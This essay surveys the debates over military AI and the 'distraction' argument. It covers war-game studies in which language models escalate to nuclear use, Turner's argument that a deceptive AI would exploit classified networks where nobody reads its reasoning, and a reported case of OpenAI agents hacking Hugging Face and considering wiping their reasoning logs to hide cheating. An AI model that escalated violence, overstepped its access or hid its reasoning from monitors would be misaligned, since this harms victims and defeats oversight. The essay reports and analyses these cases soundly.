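Lawyers and safety researchers both ask for human control. Lawyers want a person to judge whether an attack is lawful and to answer for it, while safety researchers want someone who can stop a system that goes wrong. A system can meet one of these demands without meeting the other. A dictator's drones might obey every order and massacre protesters, and drones that never hit a civilian might still set off a war between nuclear powers.

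### The campaign against killer robots

In July 2015, six months after its letter on robust and beneficial AI, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on autonomous weapons. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, along with Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They mainly argued that an arms race would make these weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because they would need no rare materials and would soon reach terrorists and warlords. They wrote little about the law of war, but they wanted much the same thing as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

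Stuart Russell, who also helped write the 2015 research priorities, became the best-known link between AI safety and the campaign. In 2017 he presented *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with the institute, at a UN meeting in Geneva. In the film, swarms of tiny drones use facial recognition to kill politicians and students. Russell has said that one shipping container could hold a million such weapons. He compares them to weapons of mass destruction because a few people could launch all of them, while a million rifles need a million people to fire them.

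Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, objected that the film relied on doubtful assumptions: that governments would mass-produce the drones, that nobody would have a good defence, and that terrorists would obtain them and coordinate a huge attack. Russell and his co-authors replied that many experts still found the comparison with weapons of mass destruction plausible, and that history didn't support Scharre's claim that a ban would fail. The war in Ukraine has since given some support to both sides. Armies there use cheap drones in enormous numbers, but they have also found defences, such as jamming the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Jamming gives them a reason to build drones that can attack without a pilot.

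Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist and another founder of the institute, had the impression that many effective altruists were sceptical of work on autonomous weapons, and answered them in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). He argued that small anti-personnel weapons could kill on a massive scale, and that autonomous weapons more broadly could make conflicts between major powers more likely or harder to contain. He also saw autonomous weapons as an early test of whether countries can agree to limit dangerous AI. If they can't agree that a machine shouldn't decide to kill somebody, they will probably find it even harder to limit systems with far greater commercial and military value.

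The argument that the campaign is an early test links it most closely to AI safety. It also makes the campaign riskier, because although a treaty would set an encouraging precedent, many years of failed talks would set a discouraging one.

### Doubts about a ban

*On AI Weapons* (2019), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reached the opposite conclusion from Aguirre's. It argued that autonomous weapons were more likely to be a good development than a bad one, though with a lot of uncertainty, and that campaigning against them was not worth the effort. People who take this view point out that machines don't panic or take revenge, and can replace soldiers who would otherwise die.

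Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge, which advises wealthy donors, took the danger more seriously but had doubts about the usual remedy, an agreement that includes every country. In *Risks from Autonomous Weapon Systems and Military AI* (2022), he advised donors to concentrate on stability between the great powers and to work with the few states most likely to build such weapons, perhaps starting with talks between two countries.

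Some of this disagreement is about scale. A drone swarm that killed 100,000 people would commit one of the worst atrocities of the century, but it would not come close to ending humanity. Someone who ranks problems only by how much they add to the risk of extinction might reasonably worry more about an AI system that warns of nuclear attacks than about any small drone. A humanitarian lawyer does not need to make that comparison, because killing one family can be a war crime.

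### Language models in simulated wars

War games have given both communities evidence that they can use. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let eight copies of a language model each govern an imaginary country for 14 turns. On every turn a country could choose from 27 kinds of action, which ranged from peace negotiations to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The researchers scored each action as follows:

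| Type of action | Points |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Keeping the status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear strike | 60 |

Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in simulated war games, where the models made decisions for countries. All five escalated to some degree, even when the game began without a conflict. The countries tended to build up their arms, and sudden jumps in violence were hard to predict. In rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without safety training was the most extreme, and justified one nuclear strike with "We have it! Let's use it." Nuclear escalation is a typical concern of AI safety, but the researchers presented these results at FAccT, an AI ethics conference.

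The scores depend on the researchers' choice of weights, which count one nuclear strike as much as 15 acts of posturing. The study also had no human players, so it couldn't show that the models were more aggressive than people. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and they were very sensitive to small changes in the scenario.

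Two studies from 2025 suggest that escalation depends heavily on which model people choose and how they use it. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues, in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, gave seven models scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend more aggressive action for the United States and Britain than for China and Russia. This comparison between countries resembles a fairness test that gives a model the same job application under different names. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter, in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, greatly reduced escalation in an existing war game by making two simple, non-technical changes. They concluded that it was too early to call for restrictions on military use.

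The problem persists in newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or conceded what its opponent wanted. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

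The deadline result is probably the most useful, because real crises have deadlines and a laboratory that tested GPT-5.2 without one would have thought it safe. Karvonen and Marks had found the same weakness in tests of hiring. However, a model playing a game may treat nuclear weapons as just part of the game, and Payne's results don't measure how often a general would follow its advice. The results are a good reason not to give a language model authority over weapons, but weaker evidence about what happens when officers use one to summarise reports.

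### Lists of targets

Much military use of AI falls outside the debate on autonomous weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made this point in a 2024 paper for the AI Now Institute, *Foundation Models and the Covert Proliferation of Military Intelligence, Surveillance, and Targeting*. They argued that policymakers had concentrated on whether AI might help somebody build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and had neglected the systems that armies already use to watch people and choose targets.

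Khlaaf and colleagues' argument is partly technical. Companies train commercial models on personal data, and nobody can reliably prevent that data from helping an army, or its enemies, to find and track people. A military system built on a commercial model also has the model's weaknesses. For example, an attacker might plant false information on websites that the developer later uses for training. Rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing power don't help much, because a targeting system needn't be very large. They recommend keeping military systems and personal data separate from commercial models.

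The best-known targeting system is Lavender, which Israel's army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew that about 10 per cent of the marks were wrong, and that they often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

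Lavender is not an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, because a person approved each strike. A treaty that bans only weapons that strike without human approval might not cover it, even though a 20-second review is hardly enough for the judgement that humanitarian law requires.

Khlaaf and colleagues are right that AI-assisted targeting already kills people, while AI-assisted biological weapons remain mostly a prediction. That doesn't mean biological weapons deserve less attention, since an engineered pandemic could kill far more people than targeting could. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI safety, has made the broader charge that talk of doom draws attention away from autonomous weapons.

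### Anthropic's two red lines

A contract dispute tested the common cause in 2026. The American defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had begun to use Claude in March 2025. That September it demanded the model for "all lawful uses", according to a court filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

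"Lawful" is a weak safeguard if the customer decides what the law allows. *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026), written by international lawyers and published by Opinio Juris, calls the phrase especially worrying because of how the administration understands its duties under humanitarian law. For example, the Pentagon had insisted that it was legal to kill people in boats off Venezuela.

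On 27 February 2026 President Trump and his secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth formally designated the company a "supply chain risk" a few days later. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the department then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

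Humanitarian campaigners and an AI safety organisation both took Anthropic's side on the red lines. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the government's decision as a clear sign that it is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards on new weapons. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark, a physicist and the institute's chair, objected to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as "affronts to our dignity and liberty" rather than as extinction risks. He also wanted lawmakers to impose the red lines, so that people's rights would not depend on a company's internal policy.

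Anthropic's position was narrower. Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026) notes that the company did not reject fully autonomous weapons in principle and accepted that they might prove critical for national defence. It wanted to keep them within safe and reliable technical limits. A campaigner who thinks no machine should ever decide to kill could not accept this position, because better technology would eventually remove Anthropic's objection.

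The red lines also did not address the problem that Khlaaf and colleagues had described. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the military already used Claude extensively, including for intelligence analysis. After an air strike hit a girls' school in Iran, he reportedly did not know whether Claude had played any part.

### The court rulings

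Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged the resulting designations in separate courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of them. The law behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she found that openly enforcing contract terms was neither. She also ruled that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for its public statements on AI.

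On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives made no difference. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had wanted to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

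Commanders need to know what a system will do, and safety researchers also dislike unpredictable behaviour. But there was little evidence of danger. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, and that the company had already resolved the refusals the court cited.

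The ruling affects alignment research as much as the law of war. Training a model to refuse some requests is a standard safety method, and on the majority's reading, the government could treat it as a security risk whether the developer wanted to protect civilians or prevent a catastrophe.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta and Catholic theologians backed Anthropic (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Anthropic has won in California for now, but the department can still exclude it under the law that the appeals court considered.

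### Google signs

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day of Anthropic's deadline. The company says its contracts prohibit using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

Google signed a contract in April that reportedly allows its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". Under the reported terms, the department should not use the AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but Google has no right to veto lawful operations. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

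DeepMind's founders sold it to Google in 2014 on the understanding that nobody would use its technology for military purposes. In 2018 DeepMind, its co-founder Demis Hassabis and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed a pledge never to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge, organised by the Future of Life Institute, combines the concerns of the AI ethics and AI safety communities. The signatories objected that there might be nobody to blame for a machine's decision to kill, and that such weapons would be dangerously destabilising.

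In February 2025 Google removed its ban on weapons work from its AI principles. Hassabis, who announced the change with a colleague, later said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google still requires the benefits to substantially outweigh the risks. He also argued that the world had become more dangerous and that companies needed to work with democratic governments. That may be a good argument for dropping the ban, but dropping it did change what Google had promised.

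*Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Google told the BBC it checks public-sector contracts against its policies and principles. There is some evidence that these checks can work. In February 2026, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources. But if the government can use a model for any lawful purpose on a classified network, Google may never learn about the uses it would want to review.

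### Turner and the silence of the association

Alex Turner was an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's *Alex Turner* records that he had earlier said he worked on existential safety because AI would "go very wrong by default". But his campaign inside Google began with present harm. In January 2026 federal agents killed two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the immigration authorities. He soon turned to the Pentagon contract as well.

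In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) says he gathered about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to Dean, who then backed Anthropic in a court filing. He also spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal for human control over each use of force and a ban on profiling people who are not under investigation. A review body of seven senior staff would have reported each year on whether Google kept to these rules. Hassabis sent the proposal to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an answer. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he left on 9 June. Dean left in August to found a company and has not publicly connected his departure with the contract.

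Turner was especially disappointed by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, founded in 2024 to be "a unified voice" for both causes. It held its Paris conference in the week of the Pentagon's ultimatum. Russell, who chairs its steering committee, called the government's behaviour an "extortion racket" from the stage and said the association would probably poll its members on a statement of support for Anthropic. Almost everyone in the hall raised a hand in favour. The association never held the poll or published a statement. Yoshua Bengio's office told Turner, without giving a reason, that Bengio would not make a statement either.

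According to Turner, interim director Mark Nitzberg said that the association needed more time, didn't know which principle to cite, and saw "pros and cons" in joining the news about Anthropic. He later said that a statement was no longer necessary because Anthropic had made its own. Neither he nor Russell seems to have replied publicly to Turner's criticism. Russell had warned in Paris that there might not be enough time before the deadline, and a young organisation may well need a procedure for such decisions, but Google didn't sign for another two months.

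The previous September, Russell, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Nitzberg had all signed a call for international "red lines" that named lethal autonomous weapons, so they evidently agreed with the principle. People disagreed in February about whether to oppose a powerful government in a particular case, and safety researchers took both sides.

### Liguori's different reason

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left Google DeepMind on 20 October. She had joined in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she began to question her work when she learned about Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military. After the Pentagon contract, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working. She did not want to help build technology that "automatically makes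 it easier to escalate the brutality of war".

Biddle contrasts her with researchers who left because they feared AI might turn against humanity. One of them was Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the public argument in September. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, supported Coxon's account and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to Fortune (2026).

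Liguori and Turner objected to the same contract but wanted different things. Turner's proposal would have allowed Google to sell AI for missile defence, logistics and some intelligence work. He signed a letter against all classified contracts only because he thought a crude rule was better than none. Liguori opposes military work on moral grounds, and in her resignation letter she also called the race to deploy AI agents in today's society "a terrible idea". A contract with strong safeguards might have kept Turner at Google for some time, but it probably wouldn't have satisfied Liguori.

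Turner also had an argument about existential risk, though he put it in an appendix. It runs roughly like this:

1. A misaligned AI would try to hide its intentions, so developers need ways to detect deception.
2. One of the best methods at present is to read the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts.
3. A classified military network is cut off from Google, so Google's specialists can't read that reasoning there.
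4. Unless the military trains its own specialists, nobody will be looking for deception.
5. A rogue AI would find such a network attractive, because it offers weak oversight and access to powerful people and weapons.

The fourth step is the weakest, since the military could hire people to do this, and Turner hopes it will. If it did, the records might also help investigators find out why a model had recommended bombing a particular building. They would not be conclusive, because a model's written reasoning can leave out the real cause of its decision, as it did in the hiring tests.

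People in AI safety mostly praised Turner. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on LessWrong, described his efforts as heroic and blamed Hassabis for denying that anything had changed. A reader of Turner's essay complained that he had mixed AI safety with controversial politics about immigration, and thought objecting to military AI should have been enough. Turner thought military AI and immigration belonged together because both were about what a government can do to people once a company has handed over its technology.

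Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, resigned earlier in October and told the BBC that Google's oversight of military AI was not meaningful or sufficient. A handful of resignations can't show what thousands of other employees think. More than 600 of them signed the letter against classified contracts. They could sign it without agreeing on a reason, so the signatures don't show whether they were thinking of Gaza, Minneapolis or a rogue AI.

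### What the UN conference decided

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its latest review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had formally proposed negotiating such rules, but their proposal failed. Russian objections to the procedure had earlier forced some official sessions to be cancelled, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

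The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted such a treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN vote the month before.

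Campaigners from both communities criticised the agreement to extend talks, and each used language more typical of the other. Tegmark complained in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* that states would go on talking "while these weapons enable atrocities". Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said delay put "civilians and humanity at risk".

The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. These rules would serve both causes fairly well. A ban on weapons that target people would cover Russell's swarms of small drones, and a ban on unpredictable ones would reduce the danger of accidental escalation. The rules would do little about target lists that an officer approves in 20 seconds, or about AI that advises leaders in a nuclear crisis.

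Other talks deal with nuclear weapons. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes an international commission's report, which recommended that AI should never be able to authorise a nuclear strike. The American and Chinese presidents had already agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of that decision. Hardly anyone in AI ethics or AI safety would disagree, but an agreement about who orders a strike doesn't cover the AI systems that might give a president a false warning.

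Some observers and former officers now think states should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, where no single country would have a veto. Supporters of a ban on landmines did this in the 1990s, and most countries joined their treaty, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Members can also leave, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to do in 2025 because they feared Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could still save civilians in many wars, but it would do much less to prevent an arms race or a nuclear crisis, because the countries most likely to cause one would probably not sign.

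## Does talk of extinction draw attention and money away from present harms?

Timnit Gebru's charge that talk of doom draws attention away from autonomous weapons is one version of the distraction argument. People who make this argument often run several claims together, although each needs different evidence:

- People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- Stories about extinction take up space in the news that present harms would otherwise get.
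- Research on extinction takes money from research on present harms.
- Legislators regulate imagined future systems and neglect existing ones.
- AI companies encourage fear of extinction to avoid liability for harm they already cause.

The claim about companies concerns their motives. A company might try to distract people and fail, and sincere warnings might distract them anyway.

### From Wired to Nature

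Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper she co-wrote about the risks of large language models. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In her 2022 Wired article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, she argued that effective altruism had shaped the research agenda and created a race to develop harmful AI systems, according to We Count's summary. On this account, people who wanted to make AI safer have made it more dangerous, which is a more serious charge than distraction.

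In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Bengio and Musk. The letter cited the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, whose authors criticised its "fearmongering and AI hype" in a reply published by DAIR (2023). They listed harms that they said the letter ignored: the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

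The two sides agreed on more than the tone suggests. *Stochastic Parrots* had proposed watermarks on synthetic media in 2021, and its authors supported the letter's request for them. They also wanted developers to disclose their training data and to answer for what their products do. They objected mainly to the letter's reasons and to who would make the decisions. They thought people such as gig workers and content moderators should have a say.

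In May 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". Later that month many leading researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives should shut down their data centres and the researchers should call for an end to such systems.

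In June the editors of *Nature* made most of these claims in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They argued that fear of an all-powerful AI encourages investment, fuels a race between nations, weakens the case for regulation and lets a few executives dominate the discussion. The philosopher Huw Price called this kind of dismissal "little short of reckless". His paper *Big bang, low bar* (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to take extinction seriously, but it doesn't settle how a funder should divide a budget, and it has no bearing on whether talk of extinction distracts people.

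### The ideologies behind general AI

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task, is largely rooted in the eugenics movement of twentieth-century Britain and America. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They connect all seven to transhumanism, the project of improving human beings through technology, which eugenicists first developed.

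Gebru and Torres add to the distraction argument with what they call "co-opting safety". Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that a company that describes its work on AGI as a safety project can present itself as a guardian of humanity's future while it releases unsafe products and avoids blame for them. Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody has specified what it should and shouldn't be used for. They would rather developers built systems for well-defined tasks.

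The engineering point is strong, and many safety researchers could accept it without accepting the history. The history is less helpful for judging warnings of extinction, since an idea with disreputable origins can still be true. The acronym also covers people who want opposite things from governments. The billionaires whom Gebru and Torres associate with these ideologies include Jaan Tallinn, a founder of the institute behind the pause letter, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who has ridiculed fears of extinction and opposes most regulation of AI.

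### After Coxon's resignation

The argument revived in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In NPR's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), he said that AI systems were improving very fast and that nobody yet knew how to control them safely. As evidence, he said that OpenAI systems had broken into another company's infrastructure without instructions, because it might help with a task, and had considered wiping the logs of their own reasoning to hide their cheating from people. According to The Irish Times, the other company was Hugging Face, and some employees at the leading laboratories began urging their executives to pause. Critics had asked roughly the same of the signatories in 2023.

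On 29 September President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House. Two days later Gebru told the news programme Democracy Now! that claims of existential risk were overblown. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) quotes her as saying that executives market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing how faulty they are. She thinks they want to regulate themselves and escape liability under existing laws, and calls the result "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it.

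The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't fit her contrast very well. An AI agent that hacks a company to do better on a test is both faulty and powerful. The incident had a real victim, so it was a present harm as well as evidence about loss of control.

Others who work on present harms reacted differently. Miranda Bogen directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. She said in *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation*, from Between The Lines, that her organisation had not focused on self-improving AI because it studies what people experience with technology today. But she thought that in both cases developers make decisions too quickly to ask whether a system is safe or wanted.

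Gebru later told CNN that talk of national security and rivalry between countries was also a distraction, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. She said that such talk, like talk of hypothetical machines, pushed algorithmic discrimination, opaque decisions and the power of a few companies into the background. If she is right, less talk of extinction might not bring more attention to discrimination, because talk of China could take its place.

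### Public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, have run the most direct test. For Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 10,800 people took part in three online experiments: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each experiment went as follows:

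1. The researchers took real news headlines with their opening lines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that only the content would differ.
2. They assigned participants to groups. One group read five items about catastrophic risk, another read five about present harms, another read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing.
3. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large the impact would be.

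The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings compared with the control group. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

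| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

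Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in June. Based on the unadjusted June figures, the true effect was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4.

Some people have concluded instead that fear of one risk adds to fear of another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong commentary, takes this view and cites Hoes and Gilardi. The February result supports this view, but the June results are too weak to confirm it. The experiments are better evidence that the two worries are largely independent, at least for a few minutes after reading.

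Participants were also more worried about present harms than about a catastrophe. Whichever headlines they had read, they thought AI was more capable of causing present harms and more likely to do so. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) cites a Pew poll that found pessimism about AI in general, with 16 per cent of Americans expecting it to be good for society and 40 per cent expecting it to be bad. The novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow, whom Salon interviewed, treats AI mainly as a labour issue. He worries about the "reverse centaur", a person directed by a machine, such as an Uber driver working for an algorithm.

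The experiments leave much untested. Reading five headlines is very different from following years of coverage. Participants could also give every risk a high rating, whereas an editor or a legislator has to leave something out. The first two experiments included a ranking, and the second asked about support for policies, but Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion on the separate ratings. The control group read nothing, so the comparison shows the effect of reading about extinction instead of nothing, while critics worry about people reading about extinction instead of bias. In comments published by the University of Zurich, Hoes made a more cautious claim than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

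### News coverage

The claim about news coverage is more plausible, because a front page has limited space. Ethicists quoted in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* blame technology leaders and the reporters who invite them to predict disaster. Superintelligence also makes a good story. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, one scholar observed that thought experiments like Bostrom's and Tegmark's are vivid and easy to talk about, which doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

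Some people in AI safety have shared the critics' irritation. Victoria Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter in 2023. She complained about "Terminator-ridden" articles that had annoyed many AI researchers and led some to dismiss the risks. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) wrote that she would be very happy if the media stopped covering superintelligence altogether and wrote about today's systems.

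There is less evidence on whether such stories displace other stories. Hoes and Gilardi cite Roe and Perkins's study of British headlines for the view that alarmist coverage often has existential themes, but we can't tell from this what editors would have printed instead. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) cite Google search data suggesting that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew in 2023 while interest in extinction rose.

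Searches don't measure newspaper coverage, and interest in everything about AI grew after ChatGPT. Suppose a newspaper published 10 articles about AI a month in 2022, 4 of them on present harms, and 40 a month in 2023, 8 of them on present harms. Coverage of present harms has doubled, but its share has halved, from 40 to 20 per cent. People who reject the distraction argument can cite the rise in coverage, while its supporters can cite the fall in share. To settle the matter, they would need to know how many articles on present harms the newspaper would have published if nobody had mentioned extinction.

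Stories about extinction can also lead to coverage of present harms. Bogen's interviewer began with Coxon's resignation, then gave Bogen the chance to talk about technology that people already live with. A few such interviews can't outweigh thousands of articles, but they show that coverage of one subject doesn't always come at the expense of the other. On current evidence, stories about extinction probably displace some coverage of present harms, but nobody knows how much.

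### Research money

Krakovna said the two kinds of research don't draw on the same money, and described "two growing pies" with little overlap. Donors such as Musk and Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety because they cared about very advanced AI, and would probably not have paid for work that applied only to today's systems. Work on present concerns sometimes gained where the two overlapped. The institute's first grant programme, for example, paid for some research on AI's economic and legal effects.

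The history of the two fields mostly supports her. Effective altruism's main donors did not fund the first FAccT conference. If AI safety had never existed, much of their money would probably have gone to fighting global poverty rather than to AI ethics.

Ethics organisations also kept their funding when talk of extinction reached the headlines. In 2023 the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two of their main supporters, made major grants to several of them, including DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. That November, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on the present effects of AI, though they didn't say over how many years. Foundations often plan grants long in advance, so funding could still have declined later.

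The much larger figures in the debate don't measure spending on AI safety. Gebru and Torres count tens of billions of dollars that billionaires have given to the TESCREAL ideologies, but that total includes money that went towards building AGI. Swoboda and colleagues report that investment in generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the previous year's figure. The foundations' entire pledge is less than 1 per cent of the 2023 investment. Any money that AI ethics and AI safety take from each other is tiny compared with what companies spend on building the systems both fields study.

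Krakovna's answer works less well for public money. A government that pays for a safety institute could have spent the same money on hiring people to enforce discrimination law, and a university with one post to fill has to choose one specialism. Her 2018 claim that AI safety was too small to cause a "brain drain" is also out of date, since Roytburg and Miller later found about as many papers on safety as on ethics. She also expected the two fields to attract different people, because someone who cares most about social justice is more likely to study bias. That is probably true of people with firm convictions, but less true of a student who likes machine learning and takes whichever fellowship is on offer.

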